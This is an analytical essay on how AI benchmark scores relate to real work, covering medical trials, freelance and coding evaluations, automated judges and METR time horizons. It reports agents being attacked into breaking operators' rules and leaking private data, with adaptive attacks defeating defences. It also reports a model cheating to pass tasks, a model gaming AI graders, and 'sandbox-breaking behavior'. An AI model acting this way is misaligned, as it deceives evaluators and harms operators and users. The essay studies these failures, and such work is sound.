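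It is harder to tell whether the games were unfamiliar to Astra. Keeping the test games private doesn't stop a developer from training a model on thousands of similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened, perhaps by accident, with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number codes for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned those codes. If Astra had trained on many similar games, its score would show that it can learn a new game of a familiar kind, but not that it can learn a new kind of task.

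Heavy prompt optimization doesn't explain this result well, though other critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attribute Astra's record scores to it. Keeping the model's reasoning and summarizing long sessions don't give it any information about how to win, and its 62.7% on the standard scaffold was also a record. ARC Prize itself raises a better objection, that the games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike many real tasks.

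*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) adds some evidence from language. Five older or smaller model set-ups were given descriptions of invented languages, without examples, and asked to write in them. The rules went against common patterns in ordinary writing, so imitating familiar text would have produced wrong answers. Results varied a lot, but at least one model clearly followed each rule, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. This shows only that models can sometimes follow unfamiliar rules, and the study is a preprint with partial results. Still, by September it was clear that models of this kind could handle new tasks despite the 0.50% in March, at least on tasks with clear feedback and a definite end.

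### Real users

Benchmark questions usually contain everything needed to answer them. People asking for help often leave out necessary details, and they also have to understand the answer and decide what to do with it.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested language models with real users in a randomized trial at Oxford. They gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted one of three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used any source of information they liked.

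When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so in only about a third of cases. The gap was smaller for deciding what to do, where the models alone were right about 56% of the time and people using them at most about 44%. On both measures, people using the models did no better than the control group.

The conversations help explain the loss. Participants often left out details that mattered, and when a model did suggest the right condition, they didn't always recognize it among the other suggestions. The inputs had shifted from complete case descriptions to fragments. The measured outcome had also changed, from the model's answer in a benchmark to the person's decision in the trial. The researchers also had language models play the patients, but these simulations didn't predict the trouble that real people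 had.

The trial shows that a model can have enough medical knowledge to identify a condition and still give people no measurable help, so a higher score on a medical exam wouldn't have fixed the problem. But the trial doesn't give a reliable estimate of how well people do with current models. The three models it tested date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing details. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and people who are actually ill might describe theirs more fully or be more careful with the answer.

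Doctors using a model would give it better descriptions, but medical records are messier than exam questions. A licensing exam question describes a patient in one paragraph, and its author has already chosen the facts that matter. A real record may contain years of notes by different people, with repetitions, gaps and irrelevant details. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), Alaa and colleagues used real clinical data to check popular benchmarks built from exam questions, and found significant gaps between what the benchmarks measure and what clinical work requires. Thellmann and colleagues cite this work as showing that high benchmark scores don't predict real-world performance. That claim goes a little too far, because Alaa and colleagues present their experiments as a proof of concept. The results are a good reason to test a model on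 real records before using it on them, but they don't show that exam scores are worthless.

### Attackers

All the accuracy figures above are averages, which can hide rare failures. These are often acceptable when they come up by chance, but they are a much bigger problem when someone is looking for them. Average-case accuracy is the share of inputs drawn from Q that a system handles correctly. Worst-case accuracy is how well it does when an attacker chooses the input from all those they can send. If the office's model mishandles one invoice in a million, its average accuracy is almost perfect, but a dishonest supplier who discovers what that invoice looks like can send it every week.

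Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. So a system that resists 99% of attacks is not very secure if attackers can retry without penalty.

The Go program KataGo shows how far a system's worst case can fall below its average. KataGo plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacker. It won by leading KataGo into unusual positions where KataGo made serious mistakes. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help.

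In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to defend KataGo, including repeated training against attackers. Some stopped the attacks that researchers already knew about, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Go ought to be an easy case because its rules are fixed and KataGo is so strong on average. An AI agent that reads emails and web pages faces a far larger range of possible inputs, many of them from strangers.

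*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar weaknesses in such agents. In a public competition, participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their operators' rules in 44 realistic scenarios, for example by revealing private data. Only about 3% of the attempts succeeded (more than 60,000), but nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models weren't consistently harder to attack. The straight-line relation that Miller and colleagues found therefore doesn't seem to extend to attacks, and a high rank on ordinary benchmarks is weak evidence that a model is secure.

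Those agents date from early 2025, and developers have since worked to make their models harder to attack. It is hard to measure whether they have succeeded, because a fixed list of attacks has the same weakness as any other fixed test. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

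## What happens when professionals judge the work?

Unfamiliar inputs and hostile users lower a model's success rate, and its score can fall just as far when only the grader changes. An automatic grader checks criteria set in advance, such as whether code passes certain tests. A client or colleague has to use the work and may notice much more.

### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified allows a direct comparison because its programming problems come from real software projects. Each project has maintainers, who decide what goes into it. A programmer proposes a change in a pull request, and a maintainer either merges it into the project or asks for corrections.

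In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a study in which four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI. Those three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Five models wrote the code, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each pull request. Most of the AI's pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted those that failed as rejected.

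The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged at the time. They accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently differ in taste and strictness, and a raw acceptance rate would hold this against the models. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For a model with a raw rate of 34%, the adjusted rate is

34% ÷ 68% = 50%

The automated score needs no adjustment, because all of the human fixes pass the tests. If the same model passed the tests on 74% of the problems, the gap between its test score and the maintainers' approval rate would be 40 percentage points before the adjustment and 24 after it. Across the five models, METR found an average gap of 34.9 points before and 24.2 after, so nearly a third of the raw gap reflects how strict and inconsistent reviewers are with human and AI work alike. Even after the adjustment,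 maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI work that passed the tests.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and the tests had missed this. These are failures of capability, at least with the scaffold the models had. Other changes worked but were badly written, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. These failures are partly due to incomplete specification, since a bug report doesn't usually explain a project's conventions, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of them. As models improved, more of their failures were of this milder kind. Claude Opus 4 got hardly more work accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of its unsuccessful attempts passed the tests and had only quality problems.

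Style preferences explain at most part of the gap, since many of the rejected changes needed more than tidying up. METR also asked the maintainers how close each change was to being ready to merge, and counted anything above 80% of the way as a success. About 85% of the human fixes met that standard, but the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

The difference is even larger when expressed as a time horizon, which is how long a 50% solvable problem takes a person. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when the tests determined success, but about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. Both numbers are rough, because the problems in SWE-bench Verified don't vary much in length.

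These results don't show that the models were incapable of writing code a maintainer would accept. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. METR says explicitly that it didn't compare people and AI on equal terms. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human fixes. But METR told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. Faulty tests in the benchmark could have made the gap look too large by failing code that a maintainer would have merged, though METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked.

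The study also doesn't show whether the gap is closing. The models' acceptance rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than their test scores, but the difference is not statistically significant when the analysis includes only the best model of each period. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is now several generations old.

### Freelance projects

Bug fixes are a small part of the work that people do on computers. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark built from a much wider range of jobs, all of which freelancers had done for paying clients. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, developed it with Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the team gathered 550 projects through freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and kept 240. The final set includes 3D models, architectural plans,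 animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. Half the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was about 29 hours.

An agent gets the client's brief and files and produces a finished piece of work. Three human evaluators compare it with what the freelancer delivered and decide by majority vote whether it fulfils the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

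Scale AI reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is less reassuring when almost every project fails. Two people who each passed a random 2.5% of the projects would agree about 95% of the time.

The best agent at launch, in October 2025, was Manus, with an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. The failures were often basic. In 45.6% of the failed projects the work was of amateur quality, and in 35.7% it was incomplete, with a video cut short or files missing. Another 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files. (Some projects failed in more than one way.)

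By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, for Anthropic's Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Press reports gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this figure covers only the 218 projects evaluators could assess before the US government restricted access to the model. The later figure of 15.8% matches 38 successes in all 240 projects.

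Some of the increase came from giving the agents a better set-up. In a review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) note that agents in the original tests had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticized the work as a demanding client might, and the first revised it. But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had these advantages too, and Fable 5 passed about twice as many projects as either. Fable 5's budget was larger, at $150 per project compared with $50 for each of the others, because its tokens cost more.

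Most of the remaining gap on this benchmark does seem to be a matter of capability. The team checked that every brief was complete and left out jobs that require talking to the client, so an agent couldn't fail because a client was vague or changed their mind. One brief clearly asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to be based on was a crude, untextured shape.

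### Can another model do the judging?

The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to see whether it could replace human evaluators. The judge is an agent that opens both versions of a project in the appropriate software and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team adjusted the judge's strictness until it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, close to the 3.3% that human evaluators accepted. They then used it on two models that they had not used for the adjustment.

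| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 (1 means an identical order). But it overstated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by 2.3. Comparing GPT-5.5's automated score of 17.9% with Fable 5's human score of 15.8% would wrongly suggest that GPT-5.5 was better at freelance work. By human judgment, it passed fewer than half as many projects as Fable 5.

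The Center for AI Safety attributes the error to the judge's weakness at using professional software. To discover that the bathroom picture was a fake, a judge has to open the 3D project and look at the shapes in it. An agent that can't use such software well enough to do the job will also struggle to check it. The agent that criticized drafts may have increased the error, since work that one AI has revised until another is satisfied could easily appeal more to a third AI than to a client. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly and much less good at working out what the user wanted. That is one person's impression, but an automated judge would be most misleading on the kind of model he describes.

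This matters for the most recent results. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists an automation rate of 41.3% for the model on the Remote Labor Index, against 21.3% for Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. If human evaluators applied the usual standard, the best rate rose from six projects in 240 to 99 in about a year. But the page doesn't name the judges, and an automated judge as generous as the one above would turn a true rate of 14% to 18% into 41.3%. The benchmark's rules call for human evaluation, so 41.3% may well be right, but it would be more convincing if the benchmark's own team had published it.

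### Better than a professional, or good enough to use?

Models were already doing far better on other tests of office work in early 2026. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, with tasks such as preparing a quote for a customer and writing up an insurance investigation. Mercor's APEX-Agents covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Brand and Burnham compared both with the Remote Labor Index as of February 2026.

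| Benchmark | Tasks | Average human time | Method of judging | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 | 7 hours | Experts compare AI and human work | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 480 | 2 hours | An AI model checks the answer against a list of facts | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | 29 hours | Experts compare AI and human work | 4% |

Experts judged AI work to be at least as good as human work on 74% of tasks in the GDPval benchmark but only 4% in another, an oddly large gap. The 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro, consists of 60% wins and 14% ties.

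Part of the explanation could be the quality of the human work used for comparison. A win rate measures how often a model beats or equals a particular person, not whether either piece of work is usable. Suppose 50% of human reports and 40% of AI reports are good enough for a client, quality varies independently, and the experts declare a tie whenever both reports are usable or both are unusable. The AI wins when only its report is usable, which happens in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of cases. The two tie in (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 50% of cases. The AI therefore wins or ties 70% of the time, although a client would accept only 40% of its reports.

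If every human report is instead usable, the same AI can no longer win. It ties only when its own report is usable, so its score falls to 40%. The Remote Labor Index is closer to this second case, because paying clients had accepted the human work and the team then filtered it for quality. Its evaluators must also decide whether a client would accept the AI's version, which is an absolute standard.

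But the human work in GDPval was probably much better than in that example. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* says that the professionals who designed its tasks had an average of 14 years' experience. Differences between the tasks must account for much of the gap. GDPval mostly asks for research and writing, delivered as text or office documents, which suits language models. Many freelance projects require several matching files in formats that models handle badly, and one serious fault can make the whole project fail. If a job has ten parts and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). However, the number of hours a person needs for a project is a poor guide to whether an agent will fail at it.

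APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three, so length can't explain its 30% either. Brand and Burnham point out that its creators used language models to help make the tasks harder, which may have made them less typical of real work. An agent also has to find the relevant files among duplicates and half-finished projects for other clients, which is more like an ordinary office than GDPval, where the model receives only what it needs. The scaffold may also have held models back by making them choose between 79 tools, many of them unfamiliar wrappers around software that models can already use.

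All three benchmarks leave out a large part of most jobs. Somebody else has already decided what needs doing, and the agent receives one complete set of instructions and hands in one piece of work. Transformer reports that models did less well on GDPval in occupations where people have to work out what a client wants without being told outright, or build connections over time. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even near-perfect scores would change these professions more than replace them, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

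GDPval has less and less room to show improvement. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI now uses an internal second version with longer assignments. It also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points above its predecessor on that version, but outsiders can't check those results.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own staff, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. Two of the six have the highest scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. One small research organisation isn't representative of all employers, but the models were current and the results come from people who knew exactly what they needed from the work.

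### From more output to more value

Work that a professional would accept may still be worth little to an employer. Instructing and correcting the AI may have taken longer than doing the job without it, or the organisation may not need more of what the AI produces.

In a randomized trial in early 2025, METR measured how AI affected the time developers took to finish tasks. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR notes that the best models at the time could fix 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. METR's study of maintainers makes the slowdown a little less surprising, since code that passes the tests but isn't fit to merge still takes time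 to read and repair.

In a follow-up with newer tools, published in 2026, developers from the original trial by contrast took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect. The follow-up had a selection problem that the original trial had largely avoided. By then, some developers wouldn't take part if it meant doing half their tasks without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. Those are presumably the developers and tasks that AI helps most, so the true saving was probably larger than the trial found. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to what current tools do for programmers, but it is still good evidence that people can badly misjudge how much AI is helping them.

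In a larger organisation, one person may save time with AI by creating extra work for someone else. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a survey of 1,150 American workers by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. Forty percent said that in the previous month they had received low-quality AI-generated work, which they or a colleague then had to redo. The sender may have counted that work as time saved. A better model would help, but so would senders reading the work before passing it on, so the lost time is as much a failure of review as of capability.

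Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the gains further along, and found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Even flawless code could produce a gap like that. Suppose coding takes up 36% of the work of getting a release out, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and coordinating. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast (a rise of 180%) and changes nothing else, a release takes

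0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of the time it used to, and the team can put out about 30% more of them. If coding took no time at all, the increase would still be only 56%. The 36% is an invented figure, and activity is a loose measure of speed, since some of the extra code may have been trivial or unnecessary. But the calculation shows how an organisation can get a modest return from a model that is very good at one part of the job. To get more, it would have to speed up the other 64%, either by reorganising the work or by using models that can do those parts as well.

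More releases don't guarantee more value either. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found no corresponding rise in downloads. Some of the extra software may have met needs too narrow to attract many users, and some may have met no need. A coding benchmark can't show which software was needed, because its tasks begin after someone has decided the code is worth writing.

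## Do measured time horizons hold for real research and engineering?

An employer can't tell from a score of 70% or 90% how much work a model could take over. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to use a more useful unit, hours of human work, and several forecasts of when AI will automate AI research extrapolate from it. But METR measures it on benchmark tasks, so it can mislead in the same ways as any other benchmark score.

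### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), these are people who know the relevant field but have no background on the particular task. The tasks come mostly from software engineering and machine learning, and range from a few seconds to more than eight hours. For each one, METR averages the times of the people who succeeded. It then has a model attempt the tasks, scores the attempts automatically, and fits a curve to the results:

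p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t. When t equals h, p is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h ÷ 4^(1/b).

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of t, so going from 10 minutes to 20 is the same size step as going from five hours to ten. t is always the time a human takes, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

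### What Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons imply

In late 2025, METR first estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, the highest at the time. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The two horizons differ by a factor of 10.7, which makes b about 0.585.

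The difference would be much smaller if a model had the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work. Its chance of success on a task of t minutes would then be 0.5^(t/289), and its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes.

| Human time | METR's curve for Opus 4.5 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% | 99.5% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 93 minutes | 66% | 80% |
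| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 28% | 3% |

So Opus 4.5 did worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, and the curve implies it would do much better on very long ones. The most likely reason is that the time a task takes a person is only part of what makes it hard for a model. Some 20-minute tasks need a skill the model lacks, and some day-long tasks are long only because they involve a lot of routine code. Combining easy and hard tasks of the same length flattens the curve, even if the model's failure rate on each task is constant.

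A model with a 50% horizon of five hours could solve half of all five-hour tasks every time and the other half never, rather than having a 50% chance on each. In that case, retrying a failed task wouldn't help, but a user who knew which tasks the model could solve could rely on it for some very long ones.

Length can matter even less on other kinds of work. On the Remote Labor Index, the benchmark of freelance projects, agents' success didn't fall as projects took people longer. If b is close to zero, the curve is flat and there is no meaningful horizon to report. Agents succeeded so rarely that a moderate effect of length would be hard to detect, but the result is still a reason not to convert every kind of work into hours.

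In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success standard doesn't address reliability at all. The estimate for Opus 4.5 partly supports him, since the model would reach 95% success only on tasks of about two minutes. But a 95% horizon would be hard to measure, because a few faulty tasks could keep even a perfect model below 95%.

### How firm the numbers are

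A flat curve also makes the horizon very sensitive to small changes in the success rate, so a modest improvement or scoring error can look like a large change in how much work a model can do. With b at 0.585, doubling the odds of success at every length multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/0.585), or about 3.3. On a five-hour task, doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 50% to 67%.

This is one reason why METR's margins of error are so wide. The 95% interval around the original estimate of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to about 21 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The new tasks raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 to 320 minutes, with an interval of about 3 to 12 hours, and the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214. METR had timed people on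 only five of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest.

Newer models soon became too capable for this suite to measure reliably, too. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR, which publishes its current estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, considers anything above 16 hours unreliable. Its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, was at least 16 hours.

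The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Errors as large as the typical difference between one person and another could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same amount also multiplies all the horizons by that amount, so the doubling time stays the same. The main exception would be if METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

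METR originally found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With the larger task suite, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. *How to game the METR plot* argues that this steady growth comes almost automatically from the choice of a logistic curve. This is partly right, because the tasks are spread over a logarithmic scale, so the horizon grows exponentially if each new model solves a few more of them. But the horizon would have stopped growing if new models had stopped solving harder tasks.

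Measured time horizons can also depend on how cheating is scored. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated, earning a passing score without doing the task as intended. METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and didn't consider either figure robust. The higher figure is at least 24 times the lower, a difference equal to over a year of progress at recent rates. Counting the attempts as failures is better for judging useful work, because no employer would have accepted them. But the lower figure may still understate what the model could have done without cheating, since it might have been able to solve some of those tasks as intended.

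### Messier tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR acknowledged from the start that its tasks were tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of the differences: the tasks can be scored automatically, rarely involve scarce resources or severe penalties for mistakes, and never require working with or against anyone else. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

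METR had looked for this problem in its original data. It rated its longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features such as scarce resources, irreversible mistakes and an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on others that took people equally long. But they improved at about the same rate on both, and METR's announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, lists subsets chosen by messiness among its checks on the trend. So Witkin's conclusion goes too far. However, none of the tasks had more than half of the 16 features, so the analysis provides little evidence about work that has most of them.

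Different kinds of work can have very different time horizons that grow at similar rates. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared results from several benchmarks. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but grew at similar rates. The horizon for self-driving grew more slowly.

METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It covers how well public models do tasks relevant to AI research. The new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks. METR now estimates that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and at that rate it grows about tenfold in a year.

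The results were weaker on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. They considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

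The models may still have made some progress on judgement. Newsroom America also reports that METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that none were useful, unless METR's bar is lower than what its staff would want to use. There is no doubling time for such work, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks that are difficult to verify to remain hard to establish.

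A natural explanation is that models get more practice on work that a program can grade, whereas a research direction may take months to prove right or wrong. The same difference limits how much one can infer from other fast-rising measures. For example, METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before also relies on easily verified tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR thinks this may exaggerate the real improvement.

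### What OpenAI and Google see in their own work

OpenAI and Google have published data on how often agents succeed at work their own staff give them. This is closer to what forecasters care about, and the time horizons are much shorter than on benchmarks. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Google's figure comes from its release of Gemini 4 Argon and covers only one period. OpenAI published monthly data in September and a longer series in November.

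Ramez Naam, a technology writer, compared these figures with estimates based on benchmarks. No direct METR measurement was available for the latest models, so he estimated their horizons from their scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Among models that METR had measured, the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five points on that index. His estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

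The gap is large even without this extrapolation. According to Naam, METR measured an 80% horizon of four hours for Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's, for a model released months earlier.

Still, the gap in success rates is smaller than "33 times" suggests. Thirty-three times 16 minutes is nearly nine hours, so the benchmark-based estimate implies that agents should complete at least 80% of tasks that take people four to eight hours. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that they complete 35%. That is a serious shortfall, but an agent that completes a third of these tasks is useful for work much longer than 16 minutes.

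Naam also argues that the real horizon is growing much more slowly than forecasts imply. He finds this at the 80% success level between June and October. But OpenAI reports large gains on longer tasks between March and October. Success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks than agents in March had on two-to-four-hour tasks, so the length of task they could handle at that lower level of success more than doubled in seven months.

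Both findings can be true if agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two success rates, and placing each group of tasks in the middle of its range, gives rough horizons for both months:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely moved. The exact numbers aren't very reliable, because each curve passes through only two points and the 80% figures extrapolate to tasks far shorter than any in the data. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because he adjusted OpenAI's data upwards and this calculation doesn't. Still, the calculation shows how progress could look rapid at a 50% success rate and stagnant at 80%.

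Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that run its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some of these differences may reflect task length, since checking on a training run is probably quicker than writing code for a system that runs models.

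### Testing the explanations for the gap

The most important question about Naam's comparison is whether its two sets of hours are equivalent. METR times people who know the field but are new to the task, whereas an OpenAI researcher has usually worked on the same code for months. Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the particular area might be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. With the full tenfold difference, a task that counts as 16 minutes inside OpenAI would count as 160 minutes on METR's scale, and the gaps would shrink from 33 and 41 times to about three and four times. Ten is the top of the estimated range, so the gaps are probably larger than that.

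Agents also succeed less often when a researcher asks for something ambiguous or impossible, or when software they depend on crashes. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for these problems, so they can't explain the 33-fold gap unless his adjustment was much too small. It's debatable whether he should have removed the whole effect, because employees get vague requests too, and part of their job is to work out what was meant or ask. The adjusted figure is better for judging how well a model carries out a clear task, but the original is better for predicting how agents will perform in an ordinary week at OpenAI.

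Selection bias is harder to correct for, because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. The success rates are too high for research as a whole if researchers delegate mainly routine work, and too low if they do the easy tasks themselves and try agents on problems they are stuck on. Agents also cost so much less than researchers that it can be worth giving them a task with a one-in-four chance of success.

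Changes in which tasks people give agents could also distort the trend. People who find that agents can handle two-hour tasks will start giving them harder ones, and success rates will then rise more slowly than ability. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose 62% to $2,400 between September and October. The mix of tasks may well have changed over that month. Giving successive models the same real tasks would separate changes in ability from changes in the task mix, but the published figures don't separate them.

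A stricter standard of success would also explain some of the gap. When maintainers rather than automatic tests judged Claude Sonnet 4.5's code, its horizon fell from about 50 minutes to 8. A similar sixfold drop, combined with a five- to sevenfold difference in timing, would account for all of the gap at both companies. That drop may not apply here, since it was measured with an older model on a set of bug fixes. But TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents also produce work that looks finished but needs substantial correction.

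If the gap comes from timing, the models are about as capable as METR's results suggest, and only the conversion into working hours was wrong. If it comes from stricter judges or messier tasks, the models are less useful than their horizons imply. Timing and grading together seem the most likely explanation, but selection makes it impossible to work out how much each contributes.

Naam's criticism is therefore strongest against people who read benchmark horizons as lengths of real jobs. It is weaker against METR, which he acknowledges understood the timing problem, and against AI 2027, a forecast published in 2025. The forecast's fast scenario has AI systems completing tasks several months long by now. Naam finds that this overestimates the length of real tasks they can complete more than a hundredfold, but he also notes that AI 2027 used METR's scale and warned that real work might differ.

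Agents can also do better than a simple reading of their measured horizon implies. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, describes such a case from February 2026. The researcher guessed that the horizon on METR's kind of software task would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Even if that guess is right for those tasks, it could be a very poor guide to an agent's daily work at OpenAI.

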